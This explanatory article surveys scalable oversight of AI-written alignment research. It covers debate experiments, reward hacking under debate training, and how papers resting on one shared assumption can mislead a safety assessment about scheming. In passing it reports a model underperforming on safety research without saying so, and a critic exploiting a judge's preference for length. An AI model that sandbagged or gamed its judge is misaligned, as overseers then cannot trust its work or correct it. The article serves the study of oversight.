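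An honest prover can also win, but only with an argument that small changes in the probabilities wouldn't overturn. If an argument has 100 independent steps that must all be right, and each has a 99.9% probability of being right, the whole argument has a probability of 90%. If the estimator assigns each step 99% instead, that falls to 37%. The prover may be unable to show that 99% is wrong, so it may lose even if every step is true. Leike accepted the same drawback, that some good arguments are rejected along with the bad ones.

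An earlier version of the paper defined this stability requirement incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error. They could do so because the claim was mathematical. Whether real alignment arguments are stable enough would be much harder to settle.

### Experiments with people and models

In early experiments, debate tended to help judges when the debaters could see a text that the judges couldn't, but it helped much less when everybody had the same information.

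Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems, either after the stronger model defended its answer alone or after it debated a critic. Debate improved the verdicts in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 percentage points on a score that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's opinion.

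Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right ones about as often as before, which raises precision. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

Debate also improves people's judgments, though not by enough to make them reliable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when judges listened to a single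 AI advocate.

Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. If people judged both sound and unsound proposals with 57.6% accuracy, their accepting a proposal would multiply its odds of being sound by only about 1.4. A vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time. These were laypeople reading short exchanges, so trained researchers might gain more. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

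Helping a judge with one verdict is easier than training a system on thousands of them, because training gives the system time to learn the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems using a weaker model's verdicts, and kept the correct answers out of training so that they could measure what went wrong. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell, but with one, accuracy stayed close to its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

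Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the critic's responses to get this result. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote much longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long responses. The team thinks debate training will probably lead to this kind of exploitation by default. Limits of up to 150 words fixed the problem, but they can also stop a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. This exploit was easy to notice, but a subtler one would be hard to find on tasks without known answers.

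*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes having AI systems cooperate to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check, instead of competing to persuade the judge. This could reduce the incentive to mislead, but the process must still end with a point the judge can check.

The debates in all these experiments were short, so a dishonest debater had little room to make a long argument with a hidden flaw. The results are encouraging for flaws that a critic can find and explain in a few sentences.

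### Why errors in AI-written research may be harder to catch

Reviewers of human research also miss errors, so AI-written research doesn't have to be flawless to be an improvement. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that its errors will be harder to catch, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. (Deliberate underperformance would make matters worse, and OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.)

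Their main reason is optimisation pressure, since training on human approval mostly leaves the errors that people don't notice.

AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't make, such as giving a scheming test a telltale file name. A less obvious mistake is writing test questions in a recognisable style. Models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model under test might work out that another AI wrote the questions, and human reviewers aren't used to checking for this.

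AI systems can also produce far more research than people can. Reviewers will be under pressure to work quickly, and a safety assessment may rest on more papers than anyone can keep in mind. Some solutions may depend on arguments that no person can follow, because they use unfamiliar concepts or patterns that a model learned from enormous amounts of data.

Some of these problems are easier to address than others. Once somebody notices an unfamiliar kind of mistake, AI critics can search every paper for it, and they can also help with the volume of work. Optimisation pressure is harder to address, because critics trained on human approval may share their trainers' blind spots. When people can't follow an argument, they can only judge how reliable its producer is.

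Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them with AI help. Litvak's test was a small version of this experiment, but with errors he chose himself. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how many hidden errors AI-written research has.

### Ten papers that share one assumption

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is careful. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next AI system isn't scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, the theory that training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers could be misleading.

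As a made-up example, suppose an assessor starts with even odds that the system is scheming, and each paper's favourable result is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, ten of them raise the odds against scheming to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of scheming.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, whether or not the system is scheming, and that if it is false, a scheming system gets favourable results as often as a harmless one. A scheming system is then 0.1 + 0.9/1,024, or about 0.101, times as likely as a harmless one to get all ten favourable results. The ten papers therefore multiply the odds that the system is harmless by only 9.9, which leaves about a 9% chance that it is scheming.

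In general, if each of n papers multiplies the odds by k when the assumption is true, and the assumption is false with probability q, the papers together multiply the odds by

1 / (q + (1 − q)/kⁿ).

This can never exceed 1/q, however many papers there are.

| Evidence | Chance of scheming |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Ten independent papers | 0.1% |
| Ten papers with one shared assumption, 10% likely to be false | 9.2% |
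| A hundred papers with the same shared assumption | 9.1% |
| Ten papers, five on each of two independent assumptions, both 10% likely to be false | 1.6% |
| Ten papers with one shared assumption, 1% likely to be false | 1.1% |

Ninety more papers that rest on the same assumption barely reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion. Using two different assumptions, or testing the shared one until it is only 1% likely to be false, cuts that risk to a fraction of what it was. So a team with cheap AI researchers should spend much of their time trying to disprove its own assumptions rather than producing more favourable results.

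That advice helps only with assumptions that somebody has noticed. Papers can also share errors because the same model wrote them, the same reviewers approved them, or everyone in the field uses the same methods. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are, so comparing papers in pairs won't find every connection. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that set this possibility aside fails at the same time.

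An assessor could ask an AI system to pick out the few papers that matter most, but would then have to trust the system's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one AI system condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second system would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from the new studies alone, and its accuracy would show how much information the new studies had preserved. People could read these few studies carefully, but if the original research contained a false assumption, a faithful summary would contain it too.

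### Splitting a hard question into parts

Debate and recursive reward modelling are both meant to break a question that nobody can judge into smaller ones that people can judge. Some of the smaller questions will still be hard. For example, to assess whether a new system is scheming, someone may have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to a system without deliberate flaws. Experts might well disagree about this, but most of these methods rely on one person being able to give a clear and correct answer.

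Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting the question is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research.

The other difficulty is combining the answers. In the simplest form of debate, the parts fit together like the steps of a proof, so a conclusion follows if every step is true. But the answers in a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another. Ten people could each judge one of the ten papers correctly and still produce a dangerously wrong assessment by treating their answers as independent.

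Barnes and Christiano ran into a version of this problem in their debates, when the likelihood of one answer depended on another. Prover-estimator debate lets the estimator assign probabilities to claims, but Bowkis and colleagues say no existing method handles correlated answers satisfactorily. Irving, who helped invent debate, is an author of both the prover-estimator paper and the Bowkis paper, so this criticism comes from someone who wants the approach to work.

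### Relying on easier tasks

Developers could instead hope that skills carry over from tasks that people can judge, as in Carlsmith's example of physics problems. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a system that has to design an experiment to test whether a model is honest. Developers can't easily grade such designs, but they can train the system to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Getting good at this may require understanding what makes models behave honestly, which should also help the system design experiments.

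But if existing tests don't measure honesty well, training on them teaches the system to predict something else. To find out whether the skill carried over, developers would also have to judge the experiments the system designs, which they couldn't do in the first place.

Optimists point out that language models already do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so models could have learned it from human feedback. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

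Leike was wary of this strategy too. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he compared relying mainly on generalisation to "flying blind", because people might not notice that it had stopped working until far too late. He preferred to let models generalise between similar tasks and have people, with AI help, check a random sample. But random checks detect only the failures that the checkers can recognise, so this approach also requires good evaluation.

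Researchers could test both strategies on questions that experts can answer and other people can't. Non-experts would supervise an AI system using the method being tested, and experts would then mark the results. Researchers could also use finished research projects that are too recent for the system to have seen. Neither test would cover questions that the best human experts can't answer, but a method that failed these tests would be a poor choice for anything harder.

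### Leike and Pfau

Jacob Pfau, who wrote the paper with Bowkis, put a version of its argument to Leike in 2026. He argued that people can trust human science, even though individual scientists often judge badly, because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. That protection disappears if copies of one model do most of the research. Small judgements also run through every part of a project, so nobody can check them separately.

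Leike agreed that correlated errors are a concern. He expects a period when AI systems do more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results. He thinks people could prompt the models during that period to avoid their shared mistakes. This should work for mistakes that people discover, but it wouldn't have helped with the ten papers unless somebody had already suspected the assumption.

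Leike wasn't very worried about most of the small judgements. But he said one of the plan's biggest weak points was getting models to do better work on fuzzy tasks, and that he would love to see more people working on it.

Pfau still worried that the models' judgement would get worse as they moved beyond what people can do. Models can now learn from many human-written examples how a good explanation relates to a proof, but there will be no such examples for research beyond human ability. Leike replied that automating research at a human level doesn't require models to generalise much beyond people, because developers can collect training data from alignment researchers. That data may be noisy, given how little safety researchers agreed about ordinary proposals in TASTE.

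Pfau answered that the models might also become too good in ways people can't understand. A system that produces many papers' worth of work in a week will develop a sense of which ideas are productive, as an experienced researcher does, and may be unable to explain it. People would have to either let the system use that sense to direct the research or give up much of the speed that made automation attractive.

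Leike acknowledged that it isn't very clear how to go far beyond human level, and said this was for the automated researcher to figure out. If it does, people will have to judge whether its answer is right, and by then the answer may be a proposal for supervising systems that none of them can follow.
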